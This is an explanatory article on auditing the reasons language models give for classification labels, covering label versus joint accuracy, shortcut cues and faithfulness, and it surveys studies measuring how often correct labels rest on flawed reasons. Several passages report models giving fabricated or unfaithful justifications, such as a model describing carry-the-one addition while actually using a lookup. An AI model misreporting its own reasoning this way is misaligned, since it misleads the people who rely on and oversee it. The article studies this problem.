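# Right label, wrong reason: auditing the justifications language models give when they classify

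## How can a label be right when the reason given for it is wrong?

Text classification assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use it to separate spam from ordinary mail, social media companies use it to find posts that break their rules, and security teams use it to sort program code into "vulnerable" and "safe". Each task used to need a program trained on thousands of sorted examples. A large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can instead label an item by following written rules, and it will explain the label on request.

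A model's *label* is the category it assigns to an item. Developers measure *label accuracy* as the share of items for which the model's label matches the *gold label*, the correct category that people have already settled on. The *stated reason*, or rationale, is the text the model gives to justify its label, and it may be a quotation, an explanation or a chain of steps. Most scoring leaves out the stated reason. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which introduces a test of how models apply moderation rules to images with text, reports that test sets for harmful content usually assess only the final label, score or response.

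In an invented example, a forum for owners of old motorcycles removes any comment that insults or threatens another member or tells a member to leave, but allows swearing and blunt criticism of a post. Someone writes, "Third time you've asked this, Dana. It's on page 4 of the damn manual. Anyone as thick as you should stay off this forum." The moderators agree on "remove" as the gold label, noting that the comment calls Dana thick. Given the rule and the comment, a language model also answers "remove", but its stated reason is that the comment threatens Dana with violence. Although the comment contains no threat, the model's answer still gets full marks because it matches the gold label.

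### Four outcomes and one score

Call a reason *sound* if what it says about the item is true and is enough, under the rule, to settle the correct label. Any other reason is *flawed*. Crossing the reason with the label gives four possible outcomes for Dana's comment:

| | Reason sound | Reason flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | "Remove": it calls Dana thick | "Remove": it threatens Dana with violence |
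| **Label wrong** | "Keep": it calls Dana thick | "Keep": it only criticises Dana's post |

In the bottom left cell, the reason contradicts the label. For example, *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations of program code that identify a vulnerability step by step and then end in the verdict "safe".

Label accuracy is the sum of the two cells in the top row. *Joint accuracy* counts only the top left cell, where both label and reason are right, so the gap between the two scores is the share of items with a right label and a flawed reason. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports all four cells for eight models on questions about what a character knows, believes or intends. Each model chose one answer-reason pair from all possible pairings of the supplied answers and reasons. Llama-3.1-8B got both right on 35.7 percent of the questions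 and only the answer right on another 13.0 percent. Its answer accuracy was therefore 48.7 percent, and more than a quarter of its correct answers came with the wrong reason. For GPT-5.6-Luna the same two cells held 77.6 and 1.8 percent, so its answer accuracy was close to its joint accuracy. Because the models picked reasons from a list instead of writing them, these shares are weak evidence of how often a reason in a model's own words is flawed.

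### Why accuracy cannot tell the cells apart

A little algebra shows how much label accuracy leaves open. Suppose for the moment that the reason a model states is the one that decides its label. Let *s* be the share of items that the model decides on sound reasons, and assume that a sound reason always leads to the right label. The model decides the remaining share, 1 − *s*, on unsound reasons, which still hit the right label some of the time. Call that hit rate *g*. Label accuracy *a* is then

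a = s + (1 − s)g

and solving for *s* gives

s = (a − g) / (1 − g).

A test of labels measures *a*. It measures neither *s* nor *g*, and one equation cannot fix two unknowns. A classifier that scores 0.9 could be any of these:

| Hit rate of unsound reasons (g) | Share decided on sound reasons (s) | Share of correct labels that rest on unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 44% |
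| 0.9 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is (1 − *s*)*g* divided by *a*. We can check the middle row with 100 items. The model labels 50 for sound reasons and gets them all right. It labels the other 50 for unsound reasons and gets 40 right. That makes 90 correct labels, 40 of them based on unsound reasons.

The assumption that sound reasons always lead to the right label is generous, as the bottom left cell suggests. If they did so only 95 percent of the time, *s* in the middle row would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and the last column would fall from 44 to 30 percent. Relaxing the assumption makes the model look better but adds a third unknown. Under the strict assumption, joint accuracy equals *s*, which is why it is worth measuring.

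Examiners faced this problem long before language models. In *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, Chernoff (1962) wrote the proportion of correct answers as *p* = λ + (1 − λ)/*r*, where λ is the proportion of people who know the answer and *r* is the number of choices. This is the equation above with *g* = 1/*r*. Chernoff's score for a correct answer, λ/*p*, is the share of correct answers that come from people who know the answer.

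Correcting for guessing is easy when the guessing is blind. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains the classic formula, which divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of choices and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. With two choices that is right minus wrong, so 90 right and 10 wrong leave 80, as in the first row of the table. But the formula fails when people can rule out some of the choices. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee doesn't know the answers to 15 four-choice questions but can eliminate one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three yields 5 right and 10 wrong on average, and the formula gives a score of 1⅔ instead of 0. Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer for this reason. A language model likewise almost always has some cue to go on, so its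 *g* is higher than chance by an amount that nobody can determine from the labels.

### What raises the hit rate of bad reasons

A label can be right by chance, especially when there are few labels to choose from. A blind guess is right half the time with two labels and a tenth of the time with ten. A yes/no label also covers many unrelated reasons. In a test for security flaws, for example, the answer "vulnerable" is scored as correct for a flawed function whichever error the model identifies. Hu and colleagues gave four models 64 pairs of functions, each pair containing a function with a known memory error and its repaired version. The models' verdicts were right 46 to 60 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing, but they named the correct type of error for only 3 to 16 percent of the vulnerable functions.

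Having more possible answers lowers *g* but does not bring it to zero. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied competition mathematics, where an answer may be any whole number from 0 to 999 or a whole formula, and still found correct answers at the end of invalid working. In one of their illustrations, a solver reduces 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets the correct answer, 1/4. In another, the working gives x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. They also suspect that models reach some correct answers by a separate route, recalling them from training data. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), which deals with AI tutors and students' mistakes, advises question writers to check whether a known error gives the correct answer for the chosen numbers, and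 to change the numbers if it does.

Uneven classes can push *g* almost to 1. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* and judged 2.7 percent of them unsafe. A program that answered "safe" every time would have a label accuracy of 97.3 percent, with a *g* of 0.973 and an *s* of zero. Researchers who work with rare categories therefore report *precision*, the share of flagged items that deserved a flag, and *recall*, the share of items deserving a flag that got one. On the same posts, Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. It missed nearly nine in ten unsafe posts, yet by those figures its label accuracy was about 97.6 percent. Researchers can use precision and recall to detect a program that always answers "safe", but not to detect a wrong reason such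 as Dana's imaginary threat, because both measures count that flag as correct.

A model can also reach the right label through a *shortcut*, a cue that often leads to the correct label without being a valid reason for it. *Model Science* (2025) explains the phrase "right for the wrong reason" with the well-known example of an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but was responding to the snow behind them. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a text example, a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 98 percent. All the real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones from other outlets. The agency's name appears in 99.2 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones. The topic field is an even stronger cue, because the two classes share no topic labels. Verma trained a classifier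 on that field alone, and it made no errors.

Verma then removed the topic field, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, but F1, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. House style runs all through an article, so deleting a few giveaway words could not remove it. When Verma tried the same kind of classifier on an independent collection of political claims, its ability to rank true claims above false ones was close to chance. Within the first collection *g* was nearly 1, but no one could have learned that from the accuracy.

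### Four standards for a reason

So far "sound" has covered two requirements, and a reason can meet one without meeting the other. People often have two more requirements in mind when they call a reason good.

A reason is *grounded* if all its factual claims can be found in the source. It is *supporting* if, supposing it were true, it would be enough to justify the label. It may also agree with the reasons that experts gave for the same item. And it is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the label. The first three can be checked by setting the reason beside the comment, the forum's rule and the moderators' note. Here are four reasons a model might give for removing the comment to Dana:

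| Stated reason for "remove" | Grounded | Supporting | Agrees with the moderators' note |
|---|---|---|---|
| It threatens Dana with violence | no | yes | no |
| It contains the word "damn" | yes | no | no |
| It tells Dana to stay off the forum | yes | yes | no |
| It calls Dana thick | yes | yes | yes |

The problem in the swearing row is probably the easiest to miss, because the claim is true. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that judge whether a picture would persuade people of a given message. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model called a picture persuasive because it showed a kitchen with a coffee machine. The picture did show one, but being about coffee is not enough to persuade anybody, and human raters found the picture unpersuasive.

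It is also hard to judge whether a reason is grounded from the reason alone. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) invented a moderation case in which a comment is removed because it uses a swear word, "which is a personal attack". The explanation sounds plausible on its own, but the commenter was using the word to praise a barbecue restaurant.

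A model's reason can be sound without matching the experts', as the third row shows. The moderators wrote down one good reason and left out another, so a model that gives the second is right but gets no credit when compared with their note. Most disagreements are harder to excuse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, choosing between two sets of short advertisements for a product named Tips. The user had set a limit of 100. Both models chose the same set as the human expert. The expert listed four points, including that the losing set never names the product and exceeds the limit, and o3's reasons matched three of them. None of o3-mini's reasons matched. It praised the winning set for its emoji and for announcing "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, but did not count the characters.

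The table has no column for faithfulness because nobody can judge it just by reading the reason. Suppose the model gives the best reason in the table, that the comment calls Dana thick, but its label flips to "keep" when someone deletes the word "damn". The label then depended on the swear word, so the stated reason is unfaithful even though it passes every other check. The poor reason about swearing would have been the faithful one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews a similar case in arithmetic. Researchers traced the internal workings of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku on sums such as 36 + 59 and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is a valid way to add but leaves out the lookup.

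In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because readers can assess only plausibility. Tests of faithfulness have to change the input or look inside the model, and these tests have their own difficulties.

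A model's explanations can improve by one standard without improving by another. Lee and colleagues trained models on explanations written from several points of view, then measured whether the reasons fitted the picture, whether the verdict followed from the reasons, and whether the verdict changed when the cited evidence did. The training improved the first two but involved a trade-off with the third. A claim that a model's reasons "improved" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the standard.

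### When a flawed reason does damage

The problem is plainest when somebody acts on the reason. Hu and colleagues give an example in which a function releases memory and a later line then reads it, a serious error known as use-after-free. The model correctly labels the code "vulnerable", but it has relied on an outdated comment, and its explanation points to an earlier line that releases nothing. An engineer who follows the explanation will change a harmless line and leave the error in place. Their manual audit found fabricated or uncheckable claims in the justifications for roughly 60 percent of correct "vulnerable" verdicts.

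Flawed reasons also matter when the data change. Suppose the three classifiers that all scored 0.9 are moved to new data on which unsound reasons give the right label only half the time. The first, with *s* at 0.8, still scores 0.9, but the second drops to 0.75 and the third to 0.5. Verma saw a milder version of this effect when classifiers trained on some news topics had to label articles on others. F1 for the simple classifier fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Most of that fall came from a different mix of real and fake articles and a badly placed cut-off, but part of it came from the classifier being less able to tell the two apart. DistilBERT, a more powerful model, lost more than twice as much of that ability, although it had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the original topics.

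If the forum tells the person who insulted Dana that the comment contained a threat, that person can appeal by showing that it didn't, and may well get a justified removal overturned. More is at stake in court. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst case.

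The fourth situation is training with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's good outputs. If the reward depends on the label alone, a lucky label with a bad reason gets as much reward as a well-founded one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, tried this at Meta, and the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but only because shorter explanations contain fewer claims to get wrong. Adding rewards for length and for the quality of the reasoning raised one model's F1 on a moderation task from 0.49 to 0.61, although the uncertainty ranges around those figures overlap. Wang and colleagues trained for joint accuracy by multiplying the reward for the reason by the reward for the label, so that an output gets no reward unless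 both are at least partly right.

### The case for scoring labels alone

Many classifiers meet none of these conditions. A spam filter, for example, moves a message to another folder, and no one asks for a reason. If people use only the label, and the test items are a fair sample of what the classifier will face, then label accuracy estimates how often the label will be right, which is what the user cares about. Verma states formally that the error rate on a benchmark equals the error rate in use only if the two sets of data have about the same distribution. When they do, a shortcut does no harm, because it will work as often in use as it did in the test.

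Asking for reasons can also make the labels worse. When Lee and colleagues took models trained on labels alone and had them write a rationale before answering, accuracy averaged over the two classes fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points. Elbakian and Carton mostly found little effect with GPT-4 and Gemini, but clear gains on two collections of long documents, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task. Label accuracy is still some evidence of how good the reasons are. Across the 19 models that Wang and colleagues compared, those with more accurate labels generally gave reasons closer to the experts', with o3-mini among the exceptions.

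It may be sensible to divide the work between models and human moderators. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a scheme in which models handle easy cases for speed and give a human moderator good reasons in hard cases, where intent or cultural context is unclear. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) likewise holds that which property of an explanation should come first depends on how the explanation will be used.

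Whether labels are enough therefore depends largely on the sampling condition, which is hard to meet. A random split of Verma's news collection meets it only for that collection. The random Bluesky posts come much closer, since Majumdar and colleagues drew them from everything posted over ten months of 2025. But only 27 of the 1,000 posts (2.7 percent) were unsafe, so catching or missing a single one changes recall by nearly four percentage points. Even a good sample goes out of date, because people who want their posts to stay up will change how they write once they learn what the filter catches.

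## How often do correct labels come with flawed reasons?

To measure how often a model gives a flawed reason for a correct label, researchers usually have someone grade the reasons for the items it labelled correctly, then report the share that fail. The results range from about 3 percent to more than 40 percent. The range is partly due to differences between models, but it also depends on the task and the definition of a flaw, so a figure means little unless the task and definition are given with it.

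### A picture quiz for doctors

An early study, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. The test used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The prompt asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, graded the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They could see the journal's answer and explanation as they graded.

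GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6 percent of the time. The physicians scored 77.8 percent without reference works, which is not significantly different from the model's score, and 95.2 percent with them. But 35.5 percent of the model's correct answers (about 60 of 169) had a flaw in at least one part of the rationale. The image description was flawed in 27.2 percent of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4 percent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 percent, with some answers flawed in more than one part. Joint accuracy, the share of all questions with both a correct answer and a flawless rationale, was therefore about 53 percent.

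Some of these flaws were small. On one question, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. On another, it picked the right answer without properly ruling out a different condition that produces the same sign in the eye. Under the grading rules, a description that missed only minor details was "partially correct", and the 35.5 percent appears to include every description not graded "correct", so the share of right answers with no good reason behind them is probably much lower.

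The physicians also disagreed about what was flawed, most of all in the image descriptions, where flaws were most common. When additional physicians regraded 34 of the cases, Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.47 for the image descriptions and 0.70 for the reasoning.

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on diagnosis questions with no images or answer options in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They checked 100 rationales for false statements of logic and found at least one in 18 percent of the correct answers. That is half the headline figure for GPT-4V, but not far from the 12.4 percent for its reasoning alone. The images in the GPT-4V study could account for much of the difference.

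### Measurements since then

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked language models to say whether a person or a language model had written a text, and to explain the verdict. Three of the co-authors, all undergraduates in computer science, judged each explanation accurate or inaccurate. For each of three large models, the counts below cover 100 human texts and 100 machine texts:

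| Model | Correct labels | Of these, explanation flawed | Wrong labels | Of these, explanation flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 142 | 50 (35%) | 58 | 48 (83%) |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 116 | 44 (38%) | 84 | 67 (80%) |
| Qwen2-72B | 129 | 43 (33%) | 71 | 57 (80%) |

The rates of flawed reasons behind correct labels are similar to the rate for the medical quiz, but the flaws were of a different kind. GPT-4V had mostly misdescribed its source, so its reasons were not grounded. For the text detectors, invented features made up only 2 to 6 percent of the flaws behind correct labels. Most of the rest were features too vague or superficial to tell a human text from a machine text, such as technical vocabulary. These reasons are grounded but not supporting. This may be partly because many texts contain no good evidence either way. When Ji and colleagues let the models answer "undecided", the proportion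 of faulty explanations fell by 13.3 percent.

The raters may have missed some lucky guesses. LLaMA3.3-70B gave 84 wrong labels. If those were blind guesses between two equally common labels, about 84 other guesses should have been right, but the raters faulted only 44 of its explanations for correct labels. The wrong labels may instead have come from misleading cues, which produce more wrong labels than right ones. Or the model may have guessed and then written explanations good enough to pass.

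In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model label 1,533 messages that ten people sent to an AI companion. Each label identified where the information needed for a reply could be found, such as the current conversation, a stored profile of the person or an earlier exchange, and the model wrote a reason for each label. A second model compared every reason with the ten messages before the labeled one and flagged 395 reasons (25.8 percent) as failing to justify the label. The most common flaw was a false claim that something was absent from the recent conversation. The researchers read 40 of the flagged reasons and confirmed that 34 were flawed, and they found no defect in 50 that the second model had passed. If 34 out of 40 is typical, about 22 percent of all the reasons were wrong.

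Behnam and colleagues contrast the 395 disputed reasons with only 7 disputed reference replies. The dataset includes a reference reply for each of the same 1,533 messages, as an example of what a good companion might have answered, and a model acting as judge checked them. The contrast is less informative than it looks because the reasons were for the location labels, not the replies, and the pipeline had already repaired or withdrawn replies that failed an earlier check. A fairer comparison is within the 395 disputed reasons. The second model also objected to the label in 80 of these cases, and objected only to the reason in the other 315, a fifth of the whole dataset.

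In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took 32 programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids and made a corrupted copy of each, for instance by flipping a sign. The corrupted programs still ran, but the physics was wrong. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they knew exactly what a good reason would have to mention. Two Google models read the code, could run tests on it, and then judged it valid or invalid and gave a short justification. They gave 488 correct verdicts of "invalid". An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, compared each justification with the working version of the program.

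On its longer thinking setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a false claim about the code in 21 percent of these justifications and named no real defect in 31 percent. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash always named at least one real defect and made false claims in 3.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, depending on the setting. A human expert graded 20 of the justifications and agreed with the judge about false claims in 18. In the other two, both from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge found a false claim and the expert did not, so the 21 percent may be slightly high.

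How much a flawed reason matters depends on what it is used for. In one of the failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a corrupted program, which produced more and more invalid numbers, and correctly rejected it. But it attributed the problem to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct, when the error was a reversed sign elsewhere. The invalid numbers are reason enough to distrust the simulation, but the explanation would mislead anyone trying to repair it.

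Gemini 2.5 Flash also rejected many valid programs. It accepted only 25 percent when thinking was switched off and the code contained misleading comments. A model that answers "invalid" this often will be right about most corrupted programs whether or not it has found the error, so its unsound reasons have a high hit rate (*g*).

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) shows why it would be meaningless to pool these studies and say that perhaps a quarter of correct labels have flawed reasons. The paper tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on four kinds of task. For every task, an LLM judge applied the same standard, marking the reasoning behind each correct answer as either fully correct or not.

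| Task | Accuracy | Right answer, flawed reasoning (share of all answers) | Right answer, flawed reasoning (share of correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67.4% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Clinical calculation | 43.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Questions about very long texts | 78.9% | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 57.7% | 24.4% | 42.3% |

The rate varied tenfold even though the model and the judge stayed the same. The most likely explanation is the answer format. The mathematics answers are whole numbers, which a model will rarely get right by chance. The science questions list the options, and Ai and colleagues attribute the high rate there to guessing. Most classification is closer to the science questions, since the labels are listed in advance and there are often only two.

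Studies also divide by different totals, as the last two columns show. Dividing by all answers makes weak models look better, because a model that is seldom right can't often be right for a bad reason. Ai and colleagues mainly studied methods that save memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about the text so far. With one of these methods, KNorm, 2.6 percent of all the mathematics answers were correct but had flawed reasoning, compared with 3.0 percent without KNorm. But the model now got only 15.2 percent of the problems right, and 16.9 percent of those correct answers had flawed reasoning, about four times the original rate. Accuracy alone would not reveal the harm done by another method, LagKV, which left accuracy on the science questions unchanged at 57.9 percent but raised the flawed share of correct answers from 42.3 to 90.2 percent.

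The overall rate of flawed explanations also depends on the mix of labels in the test. In the study of machine-written text, GPT-4o's explanations were flawed for 13 of its 64 correct "machine" labels (20 percent) and 37 of its 78 correct "human" labels (47 percent). The pooled rate was 35 percent on a test with equal numbers of machine-written and human-written texts. If most of the texts were by people, the pooled rate would be closer to 47 percent, even with the same rate for each label.

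Small changes in the grading can alter the result as much as a change of model. Behnam and colleagues ran a broader audit of their dataset twice, because their first instructions to the auditing model misdescribed one type of item and left out guidance on another. Under the first instructions, the auditor's only serious objection was to the wording of the reason on 396 items. Under the corrected instructions, this was true of 91 items. The graders' competence probably matters too. In the medical quiz, the physicians who scored highest on the questions in their specialty also tended to find the most flaws in the model's rationales, even though all of them could consult the official explanation. If weaker graders overlook flaws, some published rates of flawed reasons are too low.

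The age of the models also matters. Gemini 3.7 Flash made fewer false claims than Gemini 2.5 Flash on identical programs, which suggests that figures for GPT-4V or GPT-4o are weak evidence about current systems. A team that wants the rate for its own classifier will have to grade the reasons given for a sample of its correct labels.

### Does a flawed reason point to a wrong label?

Even if flawed reasons are common, they could help identify labels that need checking, provided they are much more common with wrong labels than with right ones. In one sense they have to be, since a model can give a sound reason for a wrong label only by contradicting itself. How useful this is in practice depends on how many right labels would also be flagged.

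Savage and colleagues found false logic behind 65 percent of wrong answers and 18 percent of correct ones. GPT-4 answered between 72 and 78 percent of these questions correctly, depending on the prompt. If 77 of 100 answers are right, about 14 of those 77 will contain false logic, as will about 15 of the 23 wrong ones. An answer with false logic therefore has about a 52 percent chance of being wrong (15 of 29), compared with about 11 percent for an answer without it (8 of 71) and 23 percent overall.

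The counts for machine-written text are similar. The raters rejected 98 of GPT-4o's explanations, 48 of which came with wrong labels, and accepted 102, 10 of which came with wrong labels. Keeping only the labels with accepted explanations would raise accuracy from 71 to 90 percent but discard 50 of the 142 correct labels.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the raters saw the model's verdict next to its explanation. A rater who can tell that the verdict is wrong is unlikely to approve an argument for it. The same thing happens in content moderation. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated a system's explanations of why certain texts were hate speech. Explanations for texts that were not hateful got lower marks for content, though they were still fluent. The lower marks were inevitable, because no explanation of why a harmless comment is hateful can be good. A flawed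 explanation can warn of a wrong label only if people can see the flaw without already knowing the right label.

A model can also give a good reason for a label marked wrong, in which case the gold label may need rechecking. *HateXScore* (2026), which introduces a way to score explanations separately from labels, notes that whether a post is hateful is often a matter of opinion, and that a well-reasoned explanation may challenge an ambiguous or mistaken gold label.

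In some tasks, a correct label is hardly any evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. Hu and colleagues, for example, audited explanations for software vulnerabilities and found about the same rate of flaws whether the verdict was right or wrong.

### Do wrong labels come with the wrong quotations?

Comparing quotations looks like a way to take the rater's opinion out of it. Elbakian and Carton had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label documents and quote the passages that justified each label. They then compared the quotations with *gold evidence*, the passages that human annotators had marked. They used 300 items from each of five collections:

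- **SciFact** asks whether a research abstract supports a claim, contradicts it or gives no information about it.
- **WikiAttack** asks whether a comment on Wikipedia is a personal attack.
- **MultiRC** asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a short text is true.
- **Evidence Inference** asks whether one treatment in a medical paper did better than another on a given outcome.
- **HealthFC** asks whether a clinical review or trial supports a claim about health.

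The researchers ran seven versions of the task. In two, the models gave only a label, either with worked examples or without. In another two, they also gave quotations, either before the label or after it. In the last three, the researchers supplied the gold evidence with the document, supplied it alone, or deleted it from the document. GPT-4's label accuracy on the five collections ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 when it had both the gold evidence and the document, and from 0.53 to 0.72 when the gold evidence was deleted, so that evidence clearly mattered. GPT-4 still got more than half the labels right without it, partly by chance and partly because many documents contained other usable evidence.

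The main comparison uses the version in which the model quotes first and labels second. For quotations, recall is the share of the gold evidence that the model quoted, and precision is the share of its quotations that belong to the gold evidence. These are GPT-4's average scores on items it labelled correctly and on items it labelled wrongly:

| Collection | Wrong labels | F1 (right / wrong) | Recall (right / wrong) | Precision (right / wrong) |
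|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 50 | 0.76 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.12 |
| WikiAttack | 77 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.18 |
| Evidence Inference | 20 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.48 |
| MultiRC | 41 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.63 |
| HealthFC | 55 | 0.37 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.36 |

Elbakian and Carton conclude that wrong labels and wrong evidence are strongly associated on some collections. The drop from 0.76 to 0.11 on SciFact seems to confirm this, but the recall figures beside it are odd because GPT-4 apparently still quoted three quarters of the gold evidence on the items it got wrong.

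This is probably because many of these items have no gold evidence. An abstract that gives no information about a claim has no passage to mark, and the WikiAttack annotators marked passages only in comments that they considered attacks. If GPT-4 wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes a phrase from it, the quote can't match anything, so precision and F1 are zero. Scoring programs commonly count recall as perfect in this case because there was nothing to find. If GPT-4 overlooks an attack and quotes nothing, F1 is also zero, so in both cases the evidence score only repeats the label score.

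We can test this on the SciFact numbers. If the recall of 0.75 and the precision of 0.12 were both genuine, GPT-4 would have had to quote roughly six passages for every gold one on the items it got wrong, compared with about one on the items it got right. That is hard to believe of short abstracts. Now suppose instead that the 50 wrong labels were made up as follows:

- 32 items had no gold evidence, and GPT-4 quoted something anyway (recall 1, precision 0, F1 0);
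- 11 items had gold evidence, and GPT-4 quoted nothing (all three scores 0);
- 7 items had quotations exactly as good as those behind correct labels (recall 0.77, precision 0.84, F1 0.76).

The averages are 0.75 for recall, 0.12 for precision and 0.11 for F1, the same as the published figures. Other mixtures might fit too, so this doesn't prove that the 50 items were like that. But the whole gap could arise even if GPT-4 chose its quotations no worse when its label was wrong. The SciFact and WikiAttack results are therefore poor evidence that bad quotations are a sign of wrong labels.

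The other three collections are a fairer test, because their items generally come with marked passages. On these, the gaps in GPT-4's F1 shrink to 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The largest gap rests on only 20 wrong labels, and the smallest is not statistically significant. Gemini's precision was also lower on all three when its label was wrong, for example 0.67 rather than 0.86 on MultiRC, though not significantly. Its F1 scores don't help here, because on Evidence Inference and HealthFC they are higher than both the recall and the precision reported beside them, which is impossible if all three cover the same answers. Bad quotations and wrong labels do seem to be connected, but only moderately.

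The wrong labels suggest why the link between finding the right evidence and choosing the right label isn't stronger. On MultiRC, 26 of GPT-4's 41 wrong labels came with most of the gold evidence, and 17 of those stayed wrong even when the researchers gave it the right passages. It had found the relevant sentences and misread them, so a person checking only the quotations would have noticed nothing wrong. On HealthFC, by contrast, GPT-4 had missed most of the gold evidence for 44 of its 55 wrong labels, and it corrected 40 of those 44 once it had the passages.

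A justification can match the gold evidence poorly without being flawed. Elbakian and Carton looked at the items where GPT-4 had missed most of the marked passages. On every collection except WikiAttack, it labelled between 51 and 76 percent of these items correctly both with the passages supplied and with them deleted. Those documents evidently contained enough other evidence to support the label.

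### Can the wording give a wrong label away?

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple program could tell from the words in a reason whether the label was correct. They didn't grade the reasons themselves. They used transcripts of mathematics lessons in which trained educators had marked six "talk moves", such as restating a student's words or pressing a student for reasoning. Four models (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled the teachers' utterances and gave a short reason whenever they marked a move as present. This produced 30,300 labels with reasons for about 10,500 different utterances, since several models labelled each one.

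The researchers trained classifiers on the words of the reasons and tested them on reasons from lessons left out of the training. The best one predicted which labels were correct with an F1 of 0.83. A program that always answered "correct" would have an F1 of about 0.70, since the published precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 54 percent of the labels were correct. The improvement is clearer in accuracy, which was 81 percent for the classifier and would be about 54 percent for that program. The published figures also imply that the classifier caught about three quarters of the wrong labels and wrongly rejected about 15 percent of the right ones, which is a good result for a classifier that never sees the lesson.

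It is less clear what the program had detected. Ahtisham and colleagues emphasise style. The reasons for wrong labels were usually longer and used more tentative words such as "might", while the reasons for right ones used more causal words such as "because". The causal words can't have contributed much, since they occurred only 0.18 times per 100 words in reasons for correct labels and 0.12 times in reasons for wrong ones. A reason of twenty-odd words would rarely contain one. The example of tentative language is doubtful too. In a reason for a wrong label, Gemini wrote that the teacher was clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". The researchers take this as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but the "might" is part of the student's idea, which the teacher was rephrasing.

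The words used in the reasons for individual moves are a more convincing clue. A teacher's utterance counts as restating only if it repeats a student's words exactly. Reasons containing "verbatim" or "repeats" tended to come with correct "restating" labels, while those containing "clarify" or "rephrase" tended to come with wrong ones. If a model labels an utterance "restating" because the teacher rephrased something, its reason doesn't support the label, and anyone with the definition can see that without knowing the gold label.

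The method worked much better for some moves than for others. The general classifier had an F1 of only 0.15 for getting students to relate to one another's ideas, while a classifier trained for that move reached 0.46. F1 also varied by model, and was above 0.85 for labels from GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for those from Claude, whose reasons for wrong labels may have read more like its reasons for right ones. Ahtisham and colleagues expect the margin to narrow as models write better. They also caution that some of the vocabulary may be specific to mathematics lessons, so a forum with its own rules would need a new set of checked labels before trying the method.

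## Can a label be true without being supported by the text?

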